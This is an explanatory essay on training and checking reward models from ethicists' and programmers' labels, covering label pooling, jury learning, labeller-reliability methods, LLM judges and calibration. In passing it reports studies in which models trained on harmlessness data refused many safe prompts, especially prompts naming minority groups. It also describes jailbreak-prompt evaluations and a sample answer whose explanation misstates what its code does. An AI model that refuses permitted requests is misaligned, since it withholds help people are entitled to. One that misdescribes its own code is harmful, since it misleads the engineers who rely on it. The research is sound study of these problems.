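The labellers' preferences are the same in every row, so the result depends only on the share of labels each group supplies. If the developer hires more programmers because they are easier to find, the reward model will favour code that collects users' location without consent. Hiring more ethicists instead will lead the model to favour code that does the same thing with a reassuring explanation. The model favours C only if programmers supply between half and two-thirds of the labels.

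The scores also fit the labels badly. In the 70% case, the best-fitting scores put A only 0.12 above C, which predicts that about 53% of labellers will prefer A to C, but 70% do. A developer could notice this mismatch, but software that keeps the highest-scoring answer would still keep A.

In the 60% case, C wins even though 60% of the labels favour A over each of the other answers. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, the Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head to head. That is welcome here because C is the better answer, but it depends on B, the bare refusal, being one of the four. Everyone prefers C to B, while the ethicists prefer B to A, so comparisons with B help C more than A. Without B, which nobody ranks first, A would win with a score of 1.2 to C's 1.0.

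Preference pairs also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, but the low-income minority need this information badly. Training on the pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

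More labels can't solve this. Suppose half of the labellers think Y is better than X by 3 units, and the other half think it is worse by 1. On average, Y is better. If the first half instead thought Y was better by only 1 unit and the other half thought it was worse by 3, X would be better on average. The comparisons split 50–50 in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish them. An ethicist's serious objection to A therefore counts no more than a programmer's mild preference for tidier code.

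Labellers who understand the rule also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If 70% of labels come from programmers and everyone ranks honestly, A wins, even though the ethicists rank it last. If the ethicists claim to prefer C to D, C's score rises to 2.3 and it wins. The programmers could then falsely rank C last, and A would win again. The ethicists' lie alone happens to improve the result, but if both groups lied, the reward model would no longer learn what either group thinks.

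The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model is trained on few labels for each prompt and generalizes from similar answers, so its scores won't match Borda points exactly. But ordinary training still doesn't correct for the size of the groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a real dataset, HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built by having human raters compare some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained three reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

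| Labels used for training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of cases, although half of its training labels were about avoiding harm. But the researchers had deliberately strengthened the conflict between the two standards by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They did this because most of the harmlessness prompts in the original data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could predict from the prompt which standard applied. The new labels were also noisy. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human raters, its labels matched theirs only 63% of the time.

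This suggests that pooling does less harm when each group labels its own kind of prompt. If programmers judged only sorting algorithms and ethicists judged only advice about friendships, a reward model could learn both standards without confusing them. But in the consent example, both groups need to look at the same answers.

### Choosing the weights openly

If the developer records who gave each label, they can choose how much influence each group has. Suppose programmers supplied 7,000 preference pairs and ethicists 3,000. Weighting each of the ethicists' pairs by 7/3 during training would give the two groups equal influence. This assumes that both groups labelled similar answers and that the developer has a reason for an equal split.

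Giving ethicists and programmers equal influence produces a tie between C and D. A 60–40 split in the programmers' favour would put C first, but only because their narrow focus on the code would happen to offset the ethicists' mistake about D. Another prompt would need a different split. The ethicists ranked D on the basis of a false belief about what its code does, and changing the weight of their ranking doesn't correct that belief.

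*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more transparent way to set the weights. The developer specifies the characteristics of the people who should fill the 12 seats of an imaginary jury. The software draws labellers from the training data who fit those seats, and a model predicts how each would judge a new text. The software averages these predictions, repeats the process with 100 different draws and reports the median of the averages.

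The method was tested on online comments that ordinary annotators, not ethicists, had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for every annotator. A version that used annotators' groups, such as race, gender and politics, but not their individual identities, had an error of 0.81. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. If the same is true of ethicists, a single "ethicist" score would hide a lot of disagreement.

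Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of these juries. On average, they changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The researchers didn't compare the moderators' juries with a jury that had the same make-up as the original annotators, so some of these changes may have come from the new model itself. But the reclassified comments were more divisive, with two randomly chosen annotators disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

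A developer could use the same method to fill eight jury seats with programmers and four with ethicists, then check how much the jury's decision depends on that split. Suppose the model predicts that each programmer would rate answer A 0.8 for acceptability and each ethicist would rate it 0.1, and the jury accepts answers that average more than 0.5. The average is 0.57, so the jury accepts A. If an ethicist replaces one programmer, the average drops to 0.51 and the jury still accepts A. If an ethicist replaces a second programmer, it drops to 0.45 and the jury rejects A. Gordon and colleagues automated this search for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. If changing two seats is enough to reverse it, the developer should probably send the answer to real people.

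Predicting each annotator's labels takes a lot of data, and the toxicity dataset had thousands of annotators. A developer with five ethicists could still learn each person's habits from many labels, but would learn little about ethicists in general by drawing 100 different juries from those five.

Jury learning also predicts what each imaginary juror would say alone, without hearing from the others. In a real jury room, a programmer could tell the ethicists that D's code ignores the consent screen, and they might change their minds. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a company could choose jurors who will give the result it wants, or blame the jury for decisions the company is responsible for. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, which wouldn't prevent either abuse but would make both easier to spot.

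### Treating disagreement as error

An older family of methods estimates how reliable each labeller is and gives more weight to labels from reliable people. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on labellers' disagreements, traces these methods to one that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. Their method assumes that each item has one true label, which is unknown, and that each labeller has their own pattern of mistakes. The software first estimates the true labels, for example by majority vote, and uses them to calculate how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake. It then estimates the true labels again, giving less weight to people who seem to make more mistakes, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

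This works well if the disagreements are mistakes. For example, the question of whether D's code sends the location before the user agrees has one correct answer, so labels from a programmer who is often wrong about such questions should count for less.

But for moral judgements, the method can treat a minority's view as evidence of incompetence. Suppose seven programmers and three ethicists judge 100 answers. Everyone accepts 40 and rejects another 40. The remaining 20 resemble answer A, and all the programmers accept them while all the ethicists reject them. The majority vote makes these 20 acceptable, for a total of 60. The programmers then appear to have made no mistakes, while the ethicists appear to have wrongly rejected a third of the acceptable answers. In the next round, the ethicists' objections count for even less. With seven ethicists and three programmers, the same calculation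 would make the programmers look unreliable. So the larger group again decides the outcome, and the software also rates the smaller group as unreliable.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) measured this effect in *NUTMEG* with simulated labellers, whose true opinions they knew because they had assigned them. They created 150 labellers, about 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often labellers answered at random. As the groups disagreed more often, Dawid and Skene's method and four alternatives, including a majority vote, became worse at recovering the smaller group's opinions but remained accurate for the larger group.

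The paper's own method, NUTMEG, assumes one true label for each group instead of one for everybody. In the simulation, it recovered most of the smaller group's opinions, and its estimates of each labeller's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes a single truth. The simulation favoured NUTMEG because members of a group always agreed unless someone answered at random. Real ethicists disagree among themselves, and NUTMEG would count an ethicist's unusual but considered view as an error.

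NUTMEG was still less accurate for the smaller group, mainly because it had too few labels from that group. When five labellers are drawn at random for each item from a population with a 20% minority, about a third of the items (0.8⁵) get no label from the minority. Developers can avoid this by assigning at least two ethicists and two programmers to each answer they want to compare.

### Keeping a score for each group

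The developer could also keep the two groups' judgements separate during training and have the reward model produce one score for the ethicists and another for the programmers. According to Xu and Jurgens, researchers often do this with a shared network that reads the text and a small separate part for each labeller or group. The model can then learn about language from all the labels and still predict each group's judgements separately.

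The developer can decide how to use the two scores later, without collecting new labels. For example, they could judge each answer by the lower of its two scores. With the Borda points from the consent example, A and B get 0, D gets 1 and C gets 2, so C wins whatever the size of the groups. But the scores have to be on comparable scales, which separately trained reward models don't guarantee. The rule also gives each group something close to a veto. And if the language model never produces C, D wins, because the ethicists still don't know what its code does.

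In the jailbreak experiment, the model trained only on harmlessness was much better than the pooled model at rejecting harmful responses, but it did no better than chance when picking the more helpful answer to an ordinary request. A developer would need both scores and a rule for using them.

If nobody recorded who gave each label, the developer can still recover some of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A response that some labellers would love and others would hate gets a wide range. The ordinary pooled model preferred harmful responses 25.1% of the time. Ranking responses by the bottom of the range (the 1st percentile) reduced this to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method is useful for old data, but a developer hiring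 ethicists and programmers can record each person's job instead.

Profession may not be the best way to group labellers. An ethicist who worries mainly about consequences might agree more with some programmers than with other ethicists. Modelling every labeller separately would capture this, but *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) says that doing so takes a lot of compute and is often impractical, and instead groups labellers by how much they agree. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) similarly infers the values behind each person's judgements and groups people by those values. These groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. Neither paper's results show how well grouping by profession would work, so a developer should check whether ethicists agree with one another more than with programmers before building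 the scorer around that division.

Scores could also represent moral considerations instead of people. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model rates each response on attributes such as care, fairness and liberty. The system then picks the response whose ratings are closest to a target profile chosen by the user. For the paper's moral dataset, three crowdworkers labelled each response. Each label counted as +1 if the response agreed with a moral rule involving the attribute, −1 if it disagreed and 0 if the attribute didn't apply. The researchers added these up and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1.

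They let opposite labels cancel because they expected this to make the labels more accurate. But if one worker gives +1, another −1 and the third 0, the response gets 0.5, the same as a response for which nobody thought the attribute was relevant. If a developer combined an ethicist's and a programmer's labels this way, a response over which the two seriously disagreed about consent would look the same as one that had nothing to do with consent.

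### Bargains and parliaments

All of these rules choose from answers the language model has already produced. People who disagree can often do better by bargaining, because they can accept a second choice or write something new.

The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from economics, picks the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose the points in the consent example measure how much each group values an answer, and both groups would get 0 without an agreement. Then C has a product of 2 × 2 = 4, D has 1 × 3 = 3, and A and B have 0, so C wins regardless of how many labels each group provided. But the result depends on what happens without an agreement. If the chatbot would then give the bare refusal, B, which is worth 0 to the programmers and 1 to the ethicists, C's product becomes 2 × 1 and D's becomes 1 × 2, so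 they tie. The developer chooses this fallback, so the developer's own views still affect the outcome.

In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed a system that can write new answers. They adapted Newberry and Ord's idea of a moral parliament, in which someone who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines delegates for each theory debating and voting. The automated version has one delegate each for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models. One writes an answer that fits the theory, one revises the other delegates' answers, and one scores answers from 0 to 1. Every answer passes through every other delegate for revision. The system then adds up each answer's three scores, weighted by the developer's confidence in each theory, and picks the answer with the highest total.

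If programmers and ethicists each had one delegate, the programmers' delegate might write answer A, and the ethicists' delegate might revise it to wait for consent. The result would be close to C, even if the language model had never produced C by itself. However, an ethicists' delegate that had learned from people who cannot read code would leave D unchanged. The final choice also uses a weighted sum, so the problem of justifying the weights remains.

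Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, without any revision, debate or vote. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 questions and answers, each with three scores that people had chosen, one for each theory, and asked for scores for 20 more. The typical error was between 0.22 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they asked the same chatbots for one overall score without any examples, and used it for all three theories. The typical error for this method ranged from 0.28 for Claude to 0.45 for Bard. The examples alone could explain the improvement, and the single score couldn't match all three scores when they differed. Ouwerx and colleagues also don't say that ethicists chose the scores, and they tested only 20 items. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a parliament would produce better answers.

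Newberry and Ord also found that a moral parliament's recommendations can be inconsistent across separate choices. For example, the parliament might choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A single score per answer can't represent these preferences, because X would have to score higher than itself. According to Ouwerx and colleagues, considering several decisions together reduces the problem but makes the debate less practical.

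### Asking each group a different question

The ethicists don't learn what D's code does under any of the methods so far. The dispute about D comes partly from a factual mistake, which a programmer can correct in a few minutes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement caused by such mistakes as noise.

This suggests dividing the work. Programmers establish what the code does, and ethicists then judge the answer knowing that fact:

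1. The ethicists read the prompt and list what they need to know about the code, such as when it sends the location and who receives it.
2. A programmer runs or reads the code in each answer and writes a short factual report, without saying which answer is better.
3. A second programmer checks some of the reports. If programmers disagree about the facts, Dawid and Skene's method is suitable, because there is a truth to find.
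4. The ethicists read each answer together with its report and give their judgement.

In the consent example, the reports would show that the code in C waits for the user to agree, while the code in A and D sends the location as soon as the app opens. They would also show that D comes with a false explanation that it waits. The ethicists would then have good reason to move D from first place to last, since it does the same harm as A and also misleads the engineer. Their new ranking might be C, B, A, D.

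The question put to the programmers has to change too. Suppose they give preferences as before, and the developer still pools the labels, with 70% coming from programmers. With the ethicists' new ranking, A would score 2.4 and C would score 2.3, so A would still win. Better-informed ethicists don't change the outcome here because most of the labels come from programmers answering a different question.

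Programmers could also take part in the moral judgement, since they have moral views too and the evidence that ethicists judge better is modest. A developer could let some programmers join the ethicists in the last step, after everyone has read the same report. The developer would then need to choose how much weight to give each group, but everyone would be answering the same question with the same facts.

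No published experiment appears to have tested this procedure with ethicists and programmers. A developer could run a small test by having ethicists judge 200 answers, half with the programmers' reports and half without. A second group of ethicists would judge the same answers with the halves swapped. If many verdicts change when the report is present, the reports are worth collecting. If few change, most of the disagreement is probably about values, or the reports omit something important.

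The procedure also creates a difficulty for the reward model, which may later have to score new answers without the kind of report the ethicists see. The report then becomes hidden context of the kind Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, although a capable model could in principle infer the report's contents from the code in the answer. A safer option is to have another model or an automated test produce a report for each new answer and include it in the reward model's input. Any errors in these reports would then affect the scores.

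A deeper problem is that facts and values can't be fully separated, because any piece of code has far more properties than a programmer can report, and somebody has to decide which ones matter. In the consent example, the programmer checks when the code sends the location because somebody already thinks consent is important. C passes this check, but it might also store each user's exact position for ten years or send it to an advertising company. An ethicist who thinks of privacy only as a matter of consent might never ask about this, and a programmer who answers only the questions on the list would never mention it.

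The wording of a factual report can depend on moral judgements. A programmer who writes that location data are "anonymous" has decided that the remaining chance of identifying someone is too small to mention. An ethicist might disagree if the users include people hiding from violent partners. It would be better for the programmer to report that the data contain no names but record where each phone is at night, and to leave the ethical judgement to the ethicists.

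Programmers should be free to add facts that nobody asked about, and ethicists should be able to ask follow-up questions before they judge. Both groups could still overlook the same thing, especially if they have similar backgrounds. The developer of a location-tracking app, for example, could also ask some of its users what they would want to know about the code, and include their questions.

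## Training and checking the reward model

A developer can use expert judgements to score new answers in two main ways. They can train a reward model on the experts' labels, or they can give a general language model a rubric the experts have written and ask it which criteria an answer meets. Researchers call a model used in the second way an LLM judge. It needs no training, and the developer can change a criterion in minutes.

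### Training a scorer or prompting one

No published comparison of LLM judges and classifiers appears to use ethicists' labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closest. It tested cheaper LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek against two ready-made classifiers, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than text. The LLMs and classifiers judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, such as whether a student's chemistry answer makes a required point. Human raters, including teaching assistants for the chemistry answers, provided the correct labels.

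The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers and took 5 to 350 times as long, but they were significantly more accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons with either classifier. These results suggest that a developer can often save a lot of money, without losing much accuracy, by using a classifier instead of an LLM judge. However, neither classifier was built to predict ethicists' judgements, and the tasks had little to do with ethics, so a reward model trained on ethicists' labels might do better or worse.

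The two kinds of scorer also made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the errors Jev was most confident about, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. So a developer who uses an LLM judge to double-check a reward model may miss many of the errors the model is most confident about.

LLM judges apply rubrics imperfectly. In *QUBRIC* (2026), they agreed with human annotators on 75–86% of yes-or-no verdicts. The DeepSeek judges tended to be lenient and the Claude judges strict, so switching judges can change which answers pass even if the rubric stays the same.

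Their stability varies too. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge assessed ten pieces of reasoning ten times each, and its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. But when Rao and Callison-Burch ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict on only 71. Over five runs on the chemistry answers, Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of items. A company can update the model behind an LLM judge without changing the model's name, whereas a developer who trains a reward model can keep the same version for as long as they like.

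*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that LLM judges agreed with human preferences more often when their rubrics drew on expert knowledge, and that small judges benefited most. The paper also used rubrics to train language models, then tested them on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Models trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. Those trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the AI had access to a reference answer, and 32.0% when it didn't. If this holds for ethics, ethicists might save time by writing good answers and letting an AI draft the criteria, though they would still need to check the criteria.

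*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that single-number rewards are "structurally inadequate" because they merge several dimensions of quality. It cites a proof that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely misses some possible standard of quality. That proof is at least as much of a problem for rubrics, since a rubric is a fixed, finite set of criteria. A reward model can sometimes learn from the labels something that experts notice but never write down.

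*OpenRubrics* (2025) combines the two approaches. It fine-tunes one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and it uses preference pairs to filter out rubrics that lead to the wrong verdict.

Public information about what the large AI companies use is patchy and mostly old. OpenAI described a trained reward model for InstructGPT in 2022. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies that have used human preferences to make their models less harmful. Both sources are weak evidence about current systems, and neither shows that any of these companies has trained a reward model on ethicists' labels.

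A developer with a few hundred expert labels should probably start with an LLM judge and use the labels to check it. With several thousand labels, it is worth training a reward model and comparing it with the judge on the same expert-labelled validation set.

### How the training works

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which already represents a lot about what text means. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next token with a scoring layer. This layer takes the list of numbers the model computes at the end of the answer, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results into a single score. Training adjusts these weights and usually some or all of the rest of the model.

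For accept-or-reject labels, a standard formula turns the score into a probability that an expert would accept the answer:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The training software then calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's verdict. Suppose the model gives answer D in the consent example a score of 1.9, which means an 87% chance of acceptance. If the expert accepts D, the loss is −ln(0.87) ≈ 0.14. If the expert has read the programmer's report and rejects D, the loss is −ln(0.13) ≈ 2.04. The software repeatedly makes small changes to the model to reduce the average loss.

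For preference pairs, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the formula that turned two scores into a probability in the discussion of pooled labels, and it can be written using only the difference between the scores:

P(C preferred to D) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of C − score of D)))

If C scores 1.6 and D scores 1.9, the difference is −0.3 and the model gives C a 43% chance of being preferred. If the expert prefers C, the loss is −ln(0.43) ≈ 0.85. Training then raises C's score and lowers D's. The size of the change is proportional to the chance the model wrongly gave D, here 57%, so a pair the model already gets right with confidence has little effect. If the scores later reach 2.3 for C and 1.2 for D, C's chance is 75% and the loss falls to 0.29.

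Lambert points out that maximising the average logarithm is different from maximising the average probability. With the logarithm, raising the probability of the expert's choice from 1% to 2% reduces the loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore puts a lot of weight on correcting confident mistakes. This is useful if the label is right, but a few careless labels can have a large effect.

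The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, this means a single score can't be read as a probability. A score of 1.6 doesn't show whether C is good enough to send to a user, so the developer also needs some accept-or-reject labels to set a threshold or train a second scoring layer.

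### Making a few expert labels go further

Ethicists' time is expensive, so a developer may want to train the reward model first on a larger, cheaper set of judgements and then on the expert labels. In the first stage, the model can learn common patterns, for example that cruelty is usually bad and that an answer should address the question. It can then learn from the expert labels the distinctions that crowdworkers miss.

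Researchers already train reward models in stages. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes models that others had trained on about 632,000 pairs from mixed sources and then on a smaller dataset called Skywork. That example doesn't show how well a first stage makes up for having few labels from ethicists. A developer could test this by training three reward models, one on the cheap labels, one on the expert labels, and one on the cheap labels followed by the expert labels, and comparing them on the expert validation set. Repeating the third model's expert stage with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels would show whether accuracy is still rising and more expert labels are worth buying.

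The cheap labels can also do harm. If the crowdworkers couldn't read code, the reward model would learn in the first stage to score D above C, and training on the expert labels would have to undo this. It would be better to leave answers with code out of the first stage, unless programmers or automated tests have checked them.

The validation set must not overlap with the training data, even partially. *Moral Stories* (2020), a dataset of short stories by crowdworkers, shows how overlap can occur. Each story has a social norm, a situation and an intention, followed by a moral action and an immoral one, each with its consequence. Every story therefore provides two examples with the same first three sentences. If a developer randomly assigned 80% of the examples to training and 20% to validation, then for about 80% of the validation examples, the other example from the same story would be in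 the training data. The model could then score well partly by remembering the stories.

The problem is worse with preference pairs. Four answers to the consent prompt produce six pairs, and with the same random split, a validation pair would almost certainly have at least one of the other five in the training data. The developer should instead put a prompt, its rewordings, any other prompts based on the same case, and all their answers in one group, then assign the whole group to either training or validation. A search for very similar texts can find connections that nobody recorded.

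A third set of groups is also worth keeping for a final test, because if the developer tries twenty versions of the reward model and picks the one that does best on the validation set, some of that version's advantage will be luck.

### Values the labels didn't put there

Even with good labels, the reward model may carry over preferences from the language model it started as. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then checked how words from lists compiled by psychologists ranked.

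On the positively worded prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did. The Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were moderate (0.40–0.43 standard deviations). Among words about moral values, the Llama-based models ranked those about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked those about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

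These models differed in other ways too, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from one Llama model and one Gemma model, using the same settings and data. The data came from general preference datasets, not ethicists' labels. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data narrowed the gap more, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 pairs. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

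Labelling 100,000 pairs at three minutes each would take one ethicist 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Most projects will have far fewer expert labels, so the choice of starting model could noticeably affect their reward models' scores. But a preference for "freedom" over "love" in one-word answers may have little effect on how a model scores a page of advice. The developer can check by training two different starting models on the same expert labels. If the two reward models disagree about an answer, an ethicist should look at it.

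### When the model and the labels disagree

A reward model can also fail to learn many of the preferences it trains on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied this with HH-RLHF, the crowdworker-labelled Anthropic dataset from the jailbreak experiment. They compared two small OpenAssistant reward models, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained on the same data plus HH-RLHF.

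On 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the first model scored the crowdworkers' choice higher 57% of the time. The second model did so only 74% of the time, even though it was trained on these pairs. Both models disagreed with the crowdworkers on 18% of the pairs, and only the second disagreed on another 8%.

Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but much of it may come from bad or arbitrary labels. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate how helpful and harmless each answer was, and it rated the two answers the same in 73% of the pairs. Its ratings also tended to differ from the crowdworkers' choices on the pairs that the reward models got wrong. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could share a bias, as Jev and the LLM judges seem to, but people often disagree about such pairs too. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about as often as this reward model matched its labels, so 74%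 isn't obviously a poor result.

The developer of a reward model trained on ethicists' labels could take 100 training pairs on which the model still disagrees with the label and show them to another ethicist, without revealing the label or the model's output. If the second ethicist mostly agrees with the model, many of the labels may be mistakes or close calls, but if they mostly agree with the labels, the model is missing something.

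Accurate labels can still be bad for training if the pairs are bad. Chehbouni and colleagues examined the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, for which crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the less harmful of two. Nobody gave the crowdworkers a definition of harm. The researchers took 4,200 of the preferred answers and sorted them into three categories, with one person judging each answer:

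| Category of preferred answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for a good reason or explains the problem | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, or fails to understand the request | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

Both answers were harmful in at least 43.7% of these cases, though the crowdworkers may have chosen correctly every time. The researchers sorted the cases themselves, and only once, so the exact shares depend on their judgement. But the harmful category is so large that moderate sorting errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

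To see what a model learns from such data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing when trained only on the helpfulness data. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. In a test that inserted the names of different groups into the same safe questions, it refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, so a model could learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign that a prompt is unsafe.

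To test this explanation, the researchers removed every training prompt that contained one of 50 such terms. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 Large and from 26% to 21% for another model, OPT, but rose slightly for the third, Pythia. So the terms seem to explain part of the problem, but probably not all of it.

A developer working with ethicists can avoid some of this with little extra work. If the ethicists also mark whether each answer is acceptable, the developer can count the pairs with no acceptable answer and have someone write a good one for those prompts. The developer can also count how often each group of people appears in prompts where the right answer is a refusal.

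### Accuracy and calibration

The basic check is how often the reward model scores the expert's choice higher on the validation set. Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure on one group of experts. Suppose the set has 280 pairs labelled by programmers and 120 by ethicists, and the model is right on 90% of the programmers' pairs but only 55% of the ethicists'. Its overall accuracy is 79.5%, yet it might do no better than chance on the ethicists' pairs, because the 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 46% to 64%.

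The developer should report the reward model's accuracy for each group, and for each ethicist who has labelled enough pairs, and compare these figures with how often the experts agree with one another. A reward model that predicts one ethicist's choices as well as another ethicist could is about as accurate as anyone could expect.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the model is. A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often experts prefer the answers. For example, when it gives answers a 70% chance of being preferred, experts should prefer them about 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the developer sorts predictions into bins by probability, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, giving more weight to bins with more pairs.

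For example, suppose the model gives the higher-scoring option a 60% chance of being preferred in each of 100 pairs, and experts prefer it in 58 of them. In another 100 pairs, the model gives the higher-scoring option a 90% chance, but experts prefer it in only 72. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.10. Most of this error comes from the second group, where the model is badly overconfident.

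A simple repair is to divide all the scores by the same number. Here, dividing by 2.33 would turn the 90% predictions into 72% and the 60% predictions into about 54%, which reduces the error to about 0.02. This doesn't change which answer scores highest, so it can't make the reward model more accurate, but it helps the developer decide which answers to send to an expert. The developer should choose the divisor using one set of expert labels and check the result on another.

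*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a public test in which a reward model scores four answers to each prompt. The study converted the scores into each answer's chance of being best. With the invented scores for the consent example (−1.5, 0.4, 1.8 and 2.1), the same conversion would give D a 51% chance and C 38%. Better-calibrated reward models were usually more accurate too, especially on safety and on whether an answer stayed on topic, but the relationship wasn't perfect, so a developer needs to check both calibration and accuracy.

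*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that good calibration on one set of answers may not carry over to another. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the Decider was fairly well calibrated on chemistry answers, with an error of 0.084, but its error was 0.148 on health conversations. Steering changes what the language model writes, so the developer will need fresh expert labels to check calibration afterwards.

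### Changing one fact, or none

A reward model can do well on ordinary validation pairs by relying on tone, length or familiar phrases. The developer can use contrast examples, pairs of texts that differ in one morally relevant fact, to test whether the model responds to such facts. For example, they might move the line in answer C that sends the location so that it runs before the user agrees. The explanation stays the same, but the code now does what D's code does. An expert would reject the new version, so its score should drop sharply.

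In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, a student research project, Fitzgerald (2024) tested classifiers trained on *Moral Stories*. They labelled the original stories correctly 99.8% of the time, but accuracy fell to as low as 51% after edits of as few as three to five words that changed the right label. A classifier that ignored the edits would get nearly all of the edited stories wrong, so if the 51% covers only those stories, the classifier responded properly to about half of the edits, which isn't quite the same as guessing. That would still be a very poor result for a scorer meant to steer a language model.

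Fitzgerald also added wording that hinted at the wrong label without changing the facts, and accuracy fell to 77%. Attaching a misleading social norm reduced accuracy only to 98.8%. The classifiers seem to have relied heavily on how the story described an action, the weakness D would exploit.

When scoring this kind of test, the developer should count a contrast pair as correct only if the reward model gets both versions right. A model that accepts both versions of C is right half the time, but it fails to distinguish between the versions in any pair.

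The opposite test rewords the input without changing anything important, and the score should stay about the same. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs to leading reward models in ways meant to preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking. The models' accuracy fell substantially, sometimes to well below random guessing. Some of the 28 kinds of change imitate everyday noise and, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), may not preserve the meaning perfectly, so part of the drop may be reasonable. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores made the models more stable, even under other kinds of change.

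LLM judges may have the same problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four prompted models on 2,939 scenarios about personal conflicts, then altered the text. Small surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4–13% range by which the models' verdicts varied without any edits. But telling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3%. In one case, an edit replaced the narrator's closing question about whether they had behaved badly with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models then switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. Some ethicists might think a lack of self-doubt matters morally, so it is worth asking them whether an edit is neutral before counting a changed score as a mistake.

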